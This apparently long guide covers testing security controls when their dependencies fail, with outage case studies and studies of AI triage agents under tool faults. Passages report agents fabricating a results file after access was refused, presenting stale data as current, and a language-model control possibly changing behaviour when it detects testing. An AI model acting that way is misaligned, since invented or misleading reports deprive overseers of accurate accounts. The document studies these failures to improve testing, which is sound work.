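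Rinehart recommends making the changes with scripts, so that testers know exactly what they changed and can undo it. The firm should rehearse recovery in the laboratory, including releasing an isolated laptop. The fault should also expire automatically after 30 minutes, in case the testers lose access.

The laptops need other protection while the control is weaker. The firm can keep running a second detector that does not use the reputation service, exclude laptops with administrator accounts, and assign an analyst to watch the group's activity. After the test, it should rescore every event from those 30 minutes with complete data. If the test is meant to measure whether analysts notice the fault, at least one manager on duty must know about it and be able to tell test alerts from real ones.

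### What a clean result proves

Suppose the control fails in a share p of cases and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not affect the chance of failure in another. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 0.99%. A control that really failed in 1% of cases would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time. To show that the failure rate is at most α, testers need at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − α) clean trials:

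| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 |

The last row is the firm's normal false-positive rate. A replay can supply 300,000 harmless events from less than a third of a day's records, too many to prepare by hand for a laboratory test. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the same formula to object detection with laser sensors, stresses that these numbers are minimums. A single failure raises the number of trials needed for a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

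A clean result also provides little information about failure rates well below the bound. With 300 trials, a control that fails in 0.1% of cases will show no failures 74% of the time, and one that fails in 0.01% will show none 97% of the time. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) states formally that if the number of trials is limited, there is a failure rate below which finding zero failures is uninformative, however varied the tests are.

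### Why 300 repeats are not 300 faults

In the firm's test, 500 laptops install one software update while the reputation service sends blank replies. If the laptops all send the control the same data, they will all get the same verdict, so the firm has run only one trial. It then can't use the formula to put the failure rate below 0.6%, even if the control isolates none of the laptops.

Suppose the control mishandles 10% of all updates when the count is missing. The chance that a test of 300 installations shows no failure depends on how many different updates it includes:

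| Test | Chance of no failures |
|---|---|
| One update, 300 times | 90% |
| 30 updates, 10 times each | 4% |
| 300 updates, once each | Practically zero |

The firm should therefore count each update, not each laptop, as one trial. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* similarly allows a whole recorded sequence to count as one trial instead of treating every frame as independent.

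Three hundred different updates would still test only one fault, the blank reply. Netflix found that its system coped when a service returned errors, but later had an incident because none of that service's servers appeared in the directory that other programs use to find them. Netflix's testing platform could cause only one type of error at each point, so its tests had not covered this failure.

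The measured failure rate also depends on the mix of test cases. Suppose the firm tests equal numbers of office programs, developer tools and rare scientific programs, and the control fails on 1%, 2% and 20% of them. The simple average is 7.7%. If these groups make up 90%, 9% and 1% of real installations, the expected failure rate in use is 0.9 × 1% + 0.09 × 2% + 0.01 × 20% = 1.3%. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends this kind of reweighting. Reweighting suits accidents better than attacks, since an attacker can choose to imitate the rare group.

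### When some trials fail

Suppose the control misses 6 of the 100 malicious programs during the outage. It has caught 94, which meets the firm's pass mark of 90, but another 100 programs might have given a different count. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of 1.3% to 10.7% for the miss rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) advises against this formula for small tests. When there are no failures, it gives an interval of zero width, as if the result were certain. In the paper's simulations with 100 trials, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

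They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. If p̂ is the observed failure rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 6 misses in 100, it runs from 2.8% to 12.5%. The true miss rate could therefore exceed 10% even though the control passed.

The firm also needs to check how often the pass mark would give the wrong result. If the mark is 90 catches in 100 trials, a control that really catches only 85% of malicious programs would pass about one time in ten. To show with 95% confidence that the control catches more than 90%, the firm would have to require at least 96 catches, but a control that really catches 97% would then fail nearly one time in five. Running more trials makes both mistakes less likely.

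### Runs with and without the fault

A failure during the test does not prove that the fault caused it, because the control also makes mistakes on normal days. Replay offers the cleanest comparison, since testers can run each event twice. Suppose they replay 1,000 harmless installations:

| | Flagged with the fault | Not flagged with the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged without the fault | 10 | 2 |
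| Not flagged without the fault | 20 | 968 |

The fault raises the number of false positives from 12 to 30, an increase of 1.8 percentage points. Only the 22 installations whose verdict changed provide evidence about the fault. If the fault had no effect, changes in each direction would be equally likely, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 2 would occur about once in 8,000 tests. The 95% interval for the increase is 0.9 to 2.7 points. If testers had used separate sets of 1,000 installations with and without the fault and found the same totals, the interval would be wider, at 0.5 to 3.1 points.

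Live tests cannot pair events in this way, because a laptop cannot have working and broken reputation data at the same time. They have to compare random groups like Netflix's instead, and need more machines to detect the same effect.

### Controls whose answers vary

A malware classifier normally gives the same file the same score every time, but a language-model agent may close an alert in one run and pass it on in the next. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend statistical models that separate the sources of this variation.

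Suppose an agent investigates 60 malicious alerts five times each and wrongly closes them in 30 of the 300 runs. If the same six alerts account for all 30 errors, the agent has a specific weakness, and running it again will not help. If every run instead has an independent 10% chance of error, the firm could run the agent three times on each alert and follow the majority, which would reduce the error rate to 2.8%. The average error rate is 10% either way, so testers have to keep the results for each alert.

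Repeats are a poor way to make the average more precise. With m alerts and k runs of each, its variance is

B/m + W/(m × k)

where B is the variance between alerts and W is the variance between runs of the same alert. Five runs on 60 alerts give B/60 + W/300, while one run on 300 alerts gives B/300 + W/300. A sensible plan is to run most alerts once and repeat a smaller set to find out how much the answers vary.

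### Checking that the test itself worked

The fault may never have reached the control. The firm's control may use saved reputation counts for up to 24 hours, so a 30-minute outage could end before any verdict depended on the missing service. Testers should count the verdicts that the control reached without reputation data, and discard the test if there were none.

A test may also report zero failures because nobody recorded them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, advises readers of such results to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm. The firm can check its own test by running it on a copy of the control that has been deliberately altered to count blanks as zero. If the test does not detect the fault, a clean result for the real control is not evidence that it works.

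Another common problem is that the tested control differs from the one in use. A vendor may retrain the model a week after the test, or the laboratory may use a different threshold. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes attaching each result to an exact configuration, with an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. A change to one component then cancels only the results that depend on that component. Nobody has yet shown that this leads to better decisions, but recording the versions and settings takes little effort and lets the firm see which tests to repeat.

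When a control has a low false-positive rate, a few wrong labels can make the measured rate far too high. Suppose testers replay 100,000 events labeled harmless, of which 100 are really malicious. The control correctly flags 95 of these and wrongly flags one harmless event. The test counts 96 false positives instead of one, so the reported rate is almost 100 times too high. Analysts should review every disagreement between the control and the labels without seeing the control's verdict. They also need to check a random sample of the agreements, because the control and the label can both be wrong.

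Vendors can also tune a product to a known test, either deliberately or by training on data that includes it. In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced a testing program that hides its datasets from model developers for this reason, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. The firm can build a private test set from its own past incidents and replace cases once the vendor has seen them. It should also include some cases newer than the model's training data.

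A language-model control may detect that it is being tested and change its behavior, even if the test is kept secret. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* argues that extra trials then add little, because the same change affects every result. Shadow mode reduces this risk because the control receives the same live events it would handle in use.

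## Cutting off, delaying and corrupting what a detector depends on

A conventional detector, such as a malware classifier or a bot-scoring model, receives data and returns a score. Unlike a language-model agent, it does not choose what to look up next. Testers can therefore send it the same events with a working dependency and with a broken one, and attribute any change in its verdicts to the fault. Such tests are very new for some types of detector. *Silent Blindness* (2026) appears to be the first fault analysis of malware detectors that read a processor's built-in performance counters, although researchers have been trying to make these detectors practical for years.

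### One fault at a time

Testers need to alter what the control receives without changing the control itself. If the control depends on a network service, they can route its queries through a relay, a program that normally passes on every reply unchanged but can drop, delay or rewrite replies on command. The relay needs a certificate that the control trusts, because otherwise the control refuses the connection and every test shows only how it handles a missing service. If the control depends on a file, testers replace the copy that it loads.

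Testers first run a fixed set of events with everything working. Then they apply one fault to one input, run the set again, restore the input and run the set a third time. The third run is easy to forget, but it matters because some programs keep using a bad value they saved during the fault.

The table shows how testers might cause five faults in the firm's reputation service and in a feature file, which lists the features a model uses.

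| Fault | Reputation service | Feature file |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | Refuse the connection, then in a second run accept it and never reply | Delete the file and restart the control |
| Delay | Hold each reply for 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 seconds | Deliver the new file an hour late |
| Age | Return counts from a day, a week and a month ago | Load last month's file |
| Truncate | Cut the reply off halfway | Cut the file in the middle of a row, then at the end of a row |
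| Corrupt | Send a blank, a word, a negative number or another file's count | Duplicate some rows, swap two columns, add rows beyond the limit |

A file cut off at the end of a row is more dangerous than one cut off partway through a row, because it still has the right format, and software that checks only the format will load it. The receiver can detect the loss by checking the file against the sender's row count or checksum (a short number computed from the file's contents).

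Tests need to try several lengths of delay because the effect can appear suddenly. The firm's control receives about 11.6 events a second. If each event needs one lookup, the average number of lookups in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the reply time. On average, fewer than one lookup is in progress when replies take 0.05 seconds, and about 116 are when replies take 10 seconds. A control that can keep only 100 lookups open would then finish 10 events a second and fall behind by 1.6 events a second. After half an hour, about 2,800 events would be waiting for a verdict, even though no lookup had failed.

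Corrupted test data should resemble what real failures produce. According to *Stress-Testing ML Pipelines with Adversarial Data Corruption* (2025), missing values in real tables mostly follow a pattern, whereas common robustness benchmarks delete values at random. The paper deals with tabular data in general, but the point applies to the firm. Suppose 50 of 1,000 harmless installations involve files released that day, and the control wrongly flags any new file whose count is missing. Deleting 10% of all counts at random would cause about five false positives. A fault that removed only the new files' counts would delete half as many values but cause 50 false positives. Testers should therefore delete values by file age, office, software version or supplier.

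For each fault, the testers record the control's verdicts, its actions, any alarms and its recovery. Actions need their own column because a control can reach the right verdict and fail to carry it out. Each verdict also needs a time, since a program may run while the control waits for a reply. Here are invented results for the firm's reputation service, from 1,000 harmless installations and 100 malicious programs:

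| Fault | Harmless flagged | Malicious missed | Alarm | Normal again after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 5 | – | – |
| Removed | 13 | 9 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Delayed by 10 seconds | 12 | 5 | None | 1 minute |
| One week old | 24 | 6 | None | 24 hours |
| Truncated | 13 | 9 | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| Blank count | 30 | 5 | None | 24 hours |

Removing the service causes the most missed malware, but an analyst knows about it within a minute. When the counts are blank, false positives more than double and no alarm goes off. The control also turns the blanks into zeros, saves them, and reuses them for a day after the service recovers. The delay changes no verdicts, but it gives malicious programs 10 seconds to run, which a report of verdicts alone would not show.

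After testing faults one at a time, testers can combine those that share a cause. For example, a broken network link might cut off both the reputation service and the route that carries alarms to the analyst.

### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's bot-scoring model depends on a feature file that the company rebuilds every five minutes and sends to its whole network. In November 2025 a bad version of this file disrupted much of the network for about three hours. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traced the cause to a change in database permissions.

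The change let database users see details of underlying tables that had been hidden. The program that builds the feature file looked up a table's columns by the table's name, without specifying the database. After the change, the results also included the columns of the underlying tables, so the file contained duplicate features. The bot-scoring software had reserved memory for at most 200 features, well above the 60 or so in use, and the new file exceeded that limit.

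The effect on customers depended on their version of the proxy, the program that handles their traffic, because Cloudflare was moving them from an old version to a new one. In the new version, the check on the number of features correctly returned an error, but the surrounding code could not handle it, so the proxy crashed and visitors received error pages. The old version kept running and gave all traffic a bot score of zero.

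Customers whose rules blocked every score below 30 then turned away legitimate visitors, because those rules also caught the zero that Cloudflare reserves for unscored requests. Cloudflare's *Challenge bad bots*, which the company updated in April 2026, suggests a rule for browser traffic that also includes zero, while its rules for general protection cover only scores from 1 to 29.

Cloudflare's firewall also gives requests an attack score, with low numbers for likely attacks. Cloudflare's *cf.waf.score* reserves 100 for requests without a score, which puts them at the harmless end of the scale. A website that blocks low bot scores and low attack scores could therefore fail closed when the bot score is missing but fail open when the attack score is missing.

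Prince gives this timeline, in UTC:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:05 | Engineers change the database permissions |
| 11:28 | First errors appear in customers' traffic (the text of the same post gives 11:20) |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 11:35 | Staff open an incident call |
| 13:05 | A storage service and a login service bypass the new proxy, which reduces the damage |
| 13:37 | Staff, now confident that the feature file is the trigger, work on restoring an earlier version |
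| 14:24 | They stop the release of new files and test the earlier one |
| 14:30 | A correct file reaches the network, and most services recover |
| 14:40–15:30 | A backlog of logins overloads the customer dashboard |
| 17:06 | The last services recover |

The automated test detected the failure after three minutes, but staff needed about two more hours to settle on the cause. They first suspected a large denial-of-service attack, in which an attacker floods a network with traffic. Cloudflare had seen a series of large attacks shortly before. Its status page, which runs on another company's systems, also went down at the same time by coincidence, and some of the team took this as further evidence of an attack. The first symptom staff investigated was in the storage service, so they rerouted traffic and limited accounts.

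The failure was also intermittent. Engineers were updating the database in stages, so the feature file was bad only when the query ran on an updated part. *Cloudflare Outage Analysis* (ThousandEyes, 2025), based on measurements from outside Cloudflare's network, describes how tests of the same service could succeed at 11:35, fail at 11:40 and succeed again at 11:45. An intermittent fault is harder to catch beforehand. If a fifth of the database has the new permissions, a tester who builds one feature file to check the change has an 80% chance of getting a good one.

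Cloudflare's mail security product kept processing messages but temporarily lost a source of reputation data on IP addresses. It detected less spam, and some checks on newly registered domains did not run. It also failed to move some messages automatically. Prince reports no critical harm to customers and says staff reviewed and corrected all affected messages.

A tester could easily miss two other effects. Most new logins failed in Access, Cloudflare's product for protecting internal applications, but users who had already logged in noticed nothing. A tester with an open session would have concluded that Access was working. Cloudflare's debugging software also slowed the network's responses, because it used so much processor time adding details to every unhandled error.

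Many customers could not change their settings during the outage because the dashboard's login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's check that a visitor is human, and Turnstile was down. According to ThousandEyes, some organizations began redirecting visitors around Cloudflare at about 11:48. Their sites came back without Cloudflare's bot scoring, and some stayed that way for a day or more. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for such organizations, including who had approved the emergency changes and whether anyone planned to undo them. A firm that expects to bypass a failed control should rehearse both the bypass and the return to normal.

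### Tests that would have caught it

Testers could have reproduced each part of the outage in a laboratory:

| Test | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Load feature files with 199, 200, 201 and 1,000 features | The proxy refuses the two files above the limit, keeps the previous one and raises an alarm |
| Load a file below the limit with duplicate features | The proxy refuses it |
| Restart the proxy when only a bad file is available | Traffic passes, with a label showing that it has no score |
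| Crash the bot-scoring software on purpose | The same |
| Send unscored requests through each blocking rule | Each rule does what its owner chose for a missing score |
| Log in to the dashboard, from a new session, while bot scoring is down | The login works |
| Alternate good and bad files every five minutes | Staff identify the file as the cause within a set time |

Prince describes the file as having doubled in size, but doubling the 60 features in use gives only 120, which is under the limit. Either the original file contained more rows than the model used, or some features appeared more than twice. A tester who ran the first test by doubling those 60 features would have seen no crash. It is safer to find each fixed limit and test just below it, at it and just above it. A buyer who cannot read the vendor's code can ask for the limits, or keep enlarging the file until the behavior changes.

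Engineers would have caught the error before any proxy received the file if they had run the query on a copy of the database with the new permissions and compared the result with the previous file. A sudden jump in the number of features is suspicious even if the file stays within the limit.

Three of the ideas behind these tests require no hindsight about which file failed: testing both sides of every fixed limit, crashing every component that the main program loads, and following every missing value through to the action it causes. A tester who applied them to Cloudflare's network in October 2025 would have had a good chance of finding both the crash and the wrong blocks.

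Recovery needs a test under load. When Cloudflare restored the feature file, waiting users and automatic retries overwhelmed the dashboard until engineers added capacity. The firm can estimate its own backlog. If events arrive at a rate a, the outage lasts for a time T and the control can process c events a second, then

time to clear the backlog = aT / (c − a)

At 11.6 events a second, a 30-minute outage leaves about 20,800 events waiting. A control that can process 15 a second needs about 100 minutes to catch up while new events keep arriving. To catch up within the 10 minutes in the firm's test statement, it would have to process about 46 a second, four times the normal rate. Retries would raise the required rate further.

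### The repairs, and an untried kill switch

After the outage, Prince promised that Cloudflare would check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks users' input, and would add more kill switches, which turn off a faulty feature across the network. On 5 December 2025, before this work was complete, an existing kill switch caused another outage. It lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare serves, according to Cloudflare (2025).

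To protect customers from a newly disclosed vulnerability, engineers were increasing how much of each request the firewall could inspect. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size, so they turned it off. They were releasing the increase gradually, but the command to turn off the tool reached the whole network within seconds. Staff had used the kill switch many times, but never on this type of rule. It skipped the rule correctly, but the old proxy then looked for a result that the rule had not produced and returned errors.

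The new proxy did not have this bug, but it had crashed in November while the old one kept serving traffic. Testing only one version would therefore have missed one of the two outages. Testers should cover every version in use and try each safety switch on every type of rule it can disable.

In a plan published on 19 December, Cloudflare identified two places where better handling of the November fault would probably have kept it from affecting customers. The software that read the feature file could have fallen back on checked default values. Failing that, the proxy could have let traffic through when the bot-scoring software crashed.

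By May 2026 Cloudflare had made both changes. If the proxy cannot read a new feature file, it keeps the last one that worked, and if it has no earlier file, it fails open. A new system called Snapstone releases configuration changes in stages, monitors the results and reverses any change that causes trouble. The April drill of emergency access was part of the same program. Cloudflare also wrote coding rules based on what it had learned, such as a requirement to check that upstream systems are in the expected state. AI reviewers now check all code against these rules.

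Cloudflare says that the November change would now affect only a small percentage of traffic before its systems detected the failure. That is plausible for the crash, since error pages appear in monitoring data at once. But the old proxy's zero scores caused no errors, so a staged release would have stopped them only if Cloudflare monitored the share of requests without a score or the share that customers' rules blocked.

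Staged release is also harder for files that change this often. A new file every five minutes makes 2,016 a week, whereas Cloudflare released changes to the software that runs customers' programs just over 50 times in one week of April 2026. Either each stage must be very short, or several versions of the feature file must be moving through the network at once.

A saved file goes out of date, so testers should also send bad files for several hours and check that someone receives an alarm about the age of the file in use.

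### Test data that hides a fault

Tests can also pass because their data never reaches the faulty code. In July 2024 an update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the definition for one type of detection rule listed 21 input fields, while the software on customers' computers supplied only 20. The rules in the update were hand-written and separate from the product's machine-learning models, but a model's input files can have the same weakness.

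CrowdStrike's 12 automated test cases all had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the software never read the missing value. Several updates with the same wildcard then worked on customers' computers. The program that checked new updates did not catch the error because it also assumed 21 inputs. On 19 July, a new rule required a specific value in the 21st field, so the software tried to read past the end of its list and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike has since added tests that use a specific value in every field, a check on the number of inputs, and staged releases.

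The firm's tests would have a similar gap if every test file had a reputation count of 5,000. The control could ignore the count or read the wrong column without changing any result. Before relying on a set of test events, testers can change one field at a time to an extreme value and check that a score or log entry changes. If changing a field never has any effect, either the model doesn't use that field or the test doesn't exercise it.

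### Twenty antivirus products with and without the internet

Buyers can consult published results for the simplest fault, a complete loss of connection. For its *Malware Protection Test* (2026), the independent testing laboratory AV-Comparatives had 20 consumer antivirus products each scan 10,000 malicious files in March 2026, both offline and online. On average, the products detected 91.2% of the files offline and 96.8% online, so they missed almost three times as many without a connection.

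| Product | Offline | Online | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 56.1% | 88.2% | 32.1 |
| Quick Heal | 70.4% | 88.3% | 17.9 |
| McAfee | 86.1% | 99.2% | 13.1 |
| Microsoft | 89.2% | 98.1% | 8.9 |
| Kaspersky | 92.1% | 97.8% | 5.7 |
| ESET | 96.4% | 96.7% | 0.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 91.2% | 96.8% | 5.6 |

Five products, including Bitdefender and K7, had the same detection rate online and offline. Among the other 15, ESET had the smallest gap and Panda the largest. McAfee was among the best products online, missing about 80 files, but it missed about 1,390 offline.

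The averages count some engines more than once, which makes the loss look smaller. Three other products use Bitdefender's engine, two others use Avast's, and three share the Avira engine. All ten products in these groups did well offline. If each group counts as one product, the averages become 87.8% offline and 95.9% online, and the gap grows from 5.6 points to about 8.

These figures describe file scans, and a product that misses a file in a scan may still stop it when it runs. AV-Comparatives executed the undetected files only with an internet connection. With that connection, the products protected the computer in 99.79% of cases on average. The test did not measure this protection offline, so Panda's 56.1% does not show the share of attacks it would stop without a connection, which could be considerably higher.

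AV-Comparatives also did not report false alarms separately for offline use. The products raised 14 on average, from 2 for Kaspersky to 54 for Panda. It warns that false alarms can be more common offline, because a disconnected product cannot check the vendor's online list of safe files. A few products may also use more aggressive detection rules offline. A product that detects almost as much malware offline as online could therefore still block more safe files when disconnected.

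The files may also have been too old to show the full value of a cloud service. AV-Comparatives stopped collecting them at the beginning of February and tested the products a month later, with the latest updates, so vendors had time to add the files to the lists stored on each computer. The cloud service could make a bigger difference for malware that appeared the same morning.

AV-Comparatives' *Operational Technology Protection Certification 2026* (2026) describes a different test, which covers execution without a connection. In January 2026 the laboratory tested protection for factory and power-station computers that have no internet access. Two products met all the requirements, according to its *Operational Technology (OT) Certification Test 2026* (2026). Vendors apply to take part, so the result offers little guidance on products outside the program.

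The firm can fill several of these gaps in its own laboratory. It should scan and run both malicious and harmless files offline, and count the false positives separately. It should repeat the test with two-week-old updates, since a laptop that has been offline for two weeks lacks recent updates as well as the cloud service. In another run, it should leave the internet connection on and block only the vendor's cloud addresses. AV-Comparatives cautions that a computer can be online while the vendor's service is unreachable, and it suggests that vendors of products that rely heavily on the cloud warn users when they lose the connection to it. The firm can record whether that warning appears and how long it takes.

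## Testing language-model agents that investigate alerts when their tools fail

A language-model agent collects most of its evidence through searches that it chooses during the investigation, so one failed search can change both what it finds and what it searches for next. By contrast, a malware classifier that loses its reputation service still receives the rest of its input.

### How a failed search can look innocent

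Suppose the firm uses an agent to triage its alerts, and one alert reports that an employee's account logged in at 3 a.m. from an unfamiliar address. The agent searches the logs for the account's earlier logins, other alerts about the address, and anything the account did afterwards. If the address belongs to a hotel network that the employee also used the previous evening, the agent can reasonably close the alert. If the account set up a rule after the login that forwards mail outside the company, the agent should escalate the alert to an analyst.

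Suppose the program that forwards the mail server's logs stopped at 2 a.m. The agent searches for mailbox changes made after 3 a.m., and the search succeeds but returns no records. The agent would get the same result if the intruder had changed nothing, or if the agent had misspelled the account name. It may then write that no suspicious activity followed the login and close the alert.

A timeout or a refused connection produces an error message, but the software between the log system and the model may turn that error into an empty list. Testers therefore need to check the exact text that the model receives.

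### What ALERT-BENCH measured

In October 2026, Tsegai and colleagues published ALERT-BENCH, a test of triage agents. They replayed four days of recorded network activity, including a labeled attack, through Wazuh, an open-source system that stores logs and raises alerts. They drew 1,247 alerts from the results, including 225 that belonged to the attack. An agent received one alert at a time and had to close or escalate it, with four search tools and a list of the network's computers to help.

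They compared five common ways of organizing an agent's work. All five used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025.

| Approach | What the agent does | Attack alerts wrongly closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then reviews its own verdict | 115 (51.1%) |
| ReAct | Uses each result to choose the next search, up to five | 116 (51.6%) |
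| Self-Consistency | Runs ReAct three times and follows the majority | 122 (54.2%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers checking questions | 158 (70.2%) |

Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt but missed far more attacks.

Many of the errors occurred when searches returned no records. ReAct closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of attack alerts after finding no records, and the fifth, Direct-Prompt, closed 80%.

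Across all five approaches, agents closed 1,148 alerts without finding any records, and 211 of these (18.4%) were attacks. Attacks made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so finding no records was almost no evidence that an alert was harmless.

Asking the agent to check its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine's review corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the agent found no new records during the review and only reinterpreted those it already had, which is also all it could do while its log search was down.

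The sample limits how far these figures apply. The comparison used one attack scenario, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules for failed web requests. Those rules raised no harmless alerts in the sample, so a filter that escalated every alert from them would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, better than any agent in the study. The results therefore mostly describe how agents handle web scanning. Only two alerts in the sample were about an intruder gaining higher privileges. Newer models may also do better than GPT-4.1.

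The log system worked throughout the test. Searches came back empty because of what the agents searched for, such as a term that appeared nowhere else in the logs. The figures therefore do not show what an agent does in an outage. They also do not show that empty results caused the wrong closures, since an alert that is hard to search for may also be hard to judge. Testers can settle both questions by replacing the search results with empty ones for randomly chosen alerts.

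### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues used these findings to design AIDA, which divides the investigation among four components. A Strategist chooses the searches and proposes a verdict. An Executor, which is ordinary software rather than a language model, runs the searches. An Adversary receives the evidence and the proposed verdict, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or gaps. A Judge then decides or requests another round. The Judge can escalate an alert only with concrete evidence of an attack, and can close one only with a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete investigation.

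On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of 225 attacks (3.1%). It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while the other approaches escalated 8.5% to 14.0%. A perfect agent would have escalated 18.0%, the share of alerts that were attacks. AIDA took 12.7 seconds per alert on average and cost about 11 cents per alert.

The challenge and judgment steps contributed less to this result than the design suggests. The Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, each time stopping it from escalating a harmless alert. This reduced false alarms but did not catch any attacks the Strategist had missed. In a smaller test on 300 alerts, removing the Adversary made no clear difference to accuracy and cut the amount of text processed by more than half.

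The improvement in catching attacks must therefore have come from the Strategist's investigation. Its instructions say to try different searches when the first ones find little, and that an alert is not harmless just because no events match. These instructions may account for much of the gain, but the study does not settle this because it varied which components took part, not the wording of their instructions.

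AIDA also did well on a second recording from the same collection, with 337 alerts. It missed one of the 20 attack alerts. The Strategist had searched for a web address that appeared only once in the logs and found only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge worked from the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the Strategist.

AIDA's Executor records a failed search separately from a search that found nothing, as every triage agent should. But Tsegai and colleagues do not report any test with a real outage, and the published procedure gives reason to run one. Each request to the Executor counts toward a limit of five per round, even if it fails. At the limit the Strategist must propose a verdict, and by the third round the Judge must close or escalate the alert. AIDA therefore reaches a verdict even if the log system is down the whole time. The Judge's instructions allow it to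 close an alert whose own text contains no sign of an attack, which would be true of many alerts about logins with a stolen password.

### Causing faults between an agent and its tools

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and replies. Testers can place a relay on this connection, as they would between a detector and its reputation service.

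*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a way to isolate the effect of a single fault. The software first runs the agent normally and saves every tool reply. It then repeats the task with the saved replies, altering one. If the agent responds by making a new request, the real tool answers it. Testers can find where the two runs first differ and attribute the difference to the altered reply. After changing the agent, they can repeat the same fault to check whether the change helped.

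They tested five agent configurations on 120 tasks, ten for each of 12 fault types. Eight of the types were accidental faults:

| Altered reply | Average tasks passed, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Changed field names | 10.0 |
| Error message | 9.4 |
| Permission denied | 8.8 |
| Timeout | 8.6 |
| Contradictory data | 5.2 |
| Out-of-date data | 5.0 |
| Answer on the wrong topic | 4.6 |
| Empty reply | 4.2 |

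In ten tasks, a tool returned an empty reply, and an agent passed only if it treated the reply as missing information rather than a negative finding. One configuration passed nine of these tasks, but two others passed only one each. In a task where the tool returned out-of-date data, three of the five configurations presented India's 2011 census figure as its current population, although the reply included the year.

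Automatic retries helped only with errors that the agent could see. For the weakest agent, they raised the pass rate on timeouts from 3 to 10 out of 10. Its pass rate on out-of-date data stayed at 3 or 4 out of 10 under every remedy. Nothing in an out-of-date reply prompts a retry. Mazumder and Lia wrote the misleading-data tasks themselves and treat these results as a hypothesis.

A realistic mix of faults can also make an agent perform much worse without stopping it. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, collected problem reports from 1,774 open-source MCP projects and injected faults in the same proportions. About 71% of the faults were explicit errors, and 91% lasted until someone repaired them. The researchers ran 25 tasks with each combination of two models and three agent frameworks, three times under each of three conditions,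 for 1,350 runs. Faults cut the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. But 88% to 97% of the runs with faults finished and gave an answer, so a monitor that counted only crashes and timeouts would have missed most of the damage.

The model with 120 billion parameters coped with faults no better than the one with 20 billion. Both came from the same family, so the result may not hold for other families. In 27 of the 450 runs with faults, the agent gave a plausible answer without proper evidence from its tools. It also did this in 21 runs without faults, so a tester who had only done runs with faults would have blamed the faults for all 27 cases.

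Agents can recover from many short interruptions. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) tested agents on 20 tasks, such as booking flights and handling support tickets, over 1,280 runs. It introduced timeouts, rate limits, and partial, out-of-date or empty tool replies. A simple agent recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%), and one that reflected on its mistakes recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%). With so few faults, the difference could be due to chance. The paper's most prominent result, a fall in success from 96.9% to 88.1%, came from rewording the tasks, not from tool failures.

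The position of an error message in the conversation can affect what an agent does next. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models. They left the error in the tool's reply, where it normally appears, and added a message in the user's turn that repeated the error and advised the model to retry, correct the request or stop. On ToolMaze, a public set of tasks with tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones. It made no measurable difference on another set of tasks, Loud/Quiet.

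Removing the failed request from the conversation could make a model less likely to stop when it should. Llama 3.3 70B correctly stopped after 95% of the errors it could not fix when given the normal error message, but after only 2% when the researchers replaced the failed exchange with a note.

They also tested a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused access. With normal error messages, the agent still wrote a results file, which could only contain invented data, in two of six runs with one model and three of six with another. With the added message, it reported the problem in all 12 runs. A triage agent might similarly describe logs it never managed to read. The firm should therefore test the complete product, and repeat the test when the vendor changes how the product passes on errors, even if the model stays the same.

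None of these four studies used security alerts, and most of their tasks had a result that someone could check. The difference between visible errors and misleading replies probably also applies to alert triage, because it depends on what information reaches the agent, but the percentages may be different. A search that finds nothing is unusual in flight booking but routine in an investigation, so a triage agent has less reason to suspect an empty reply.

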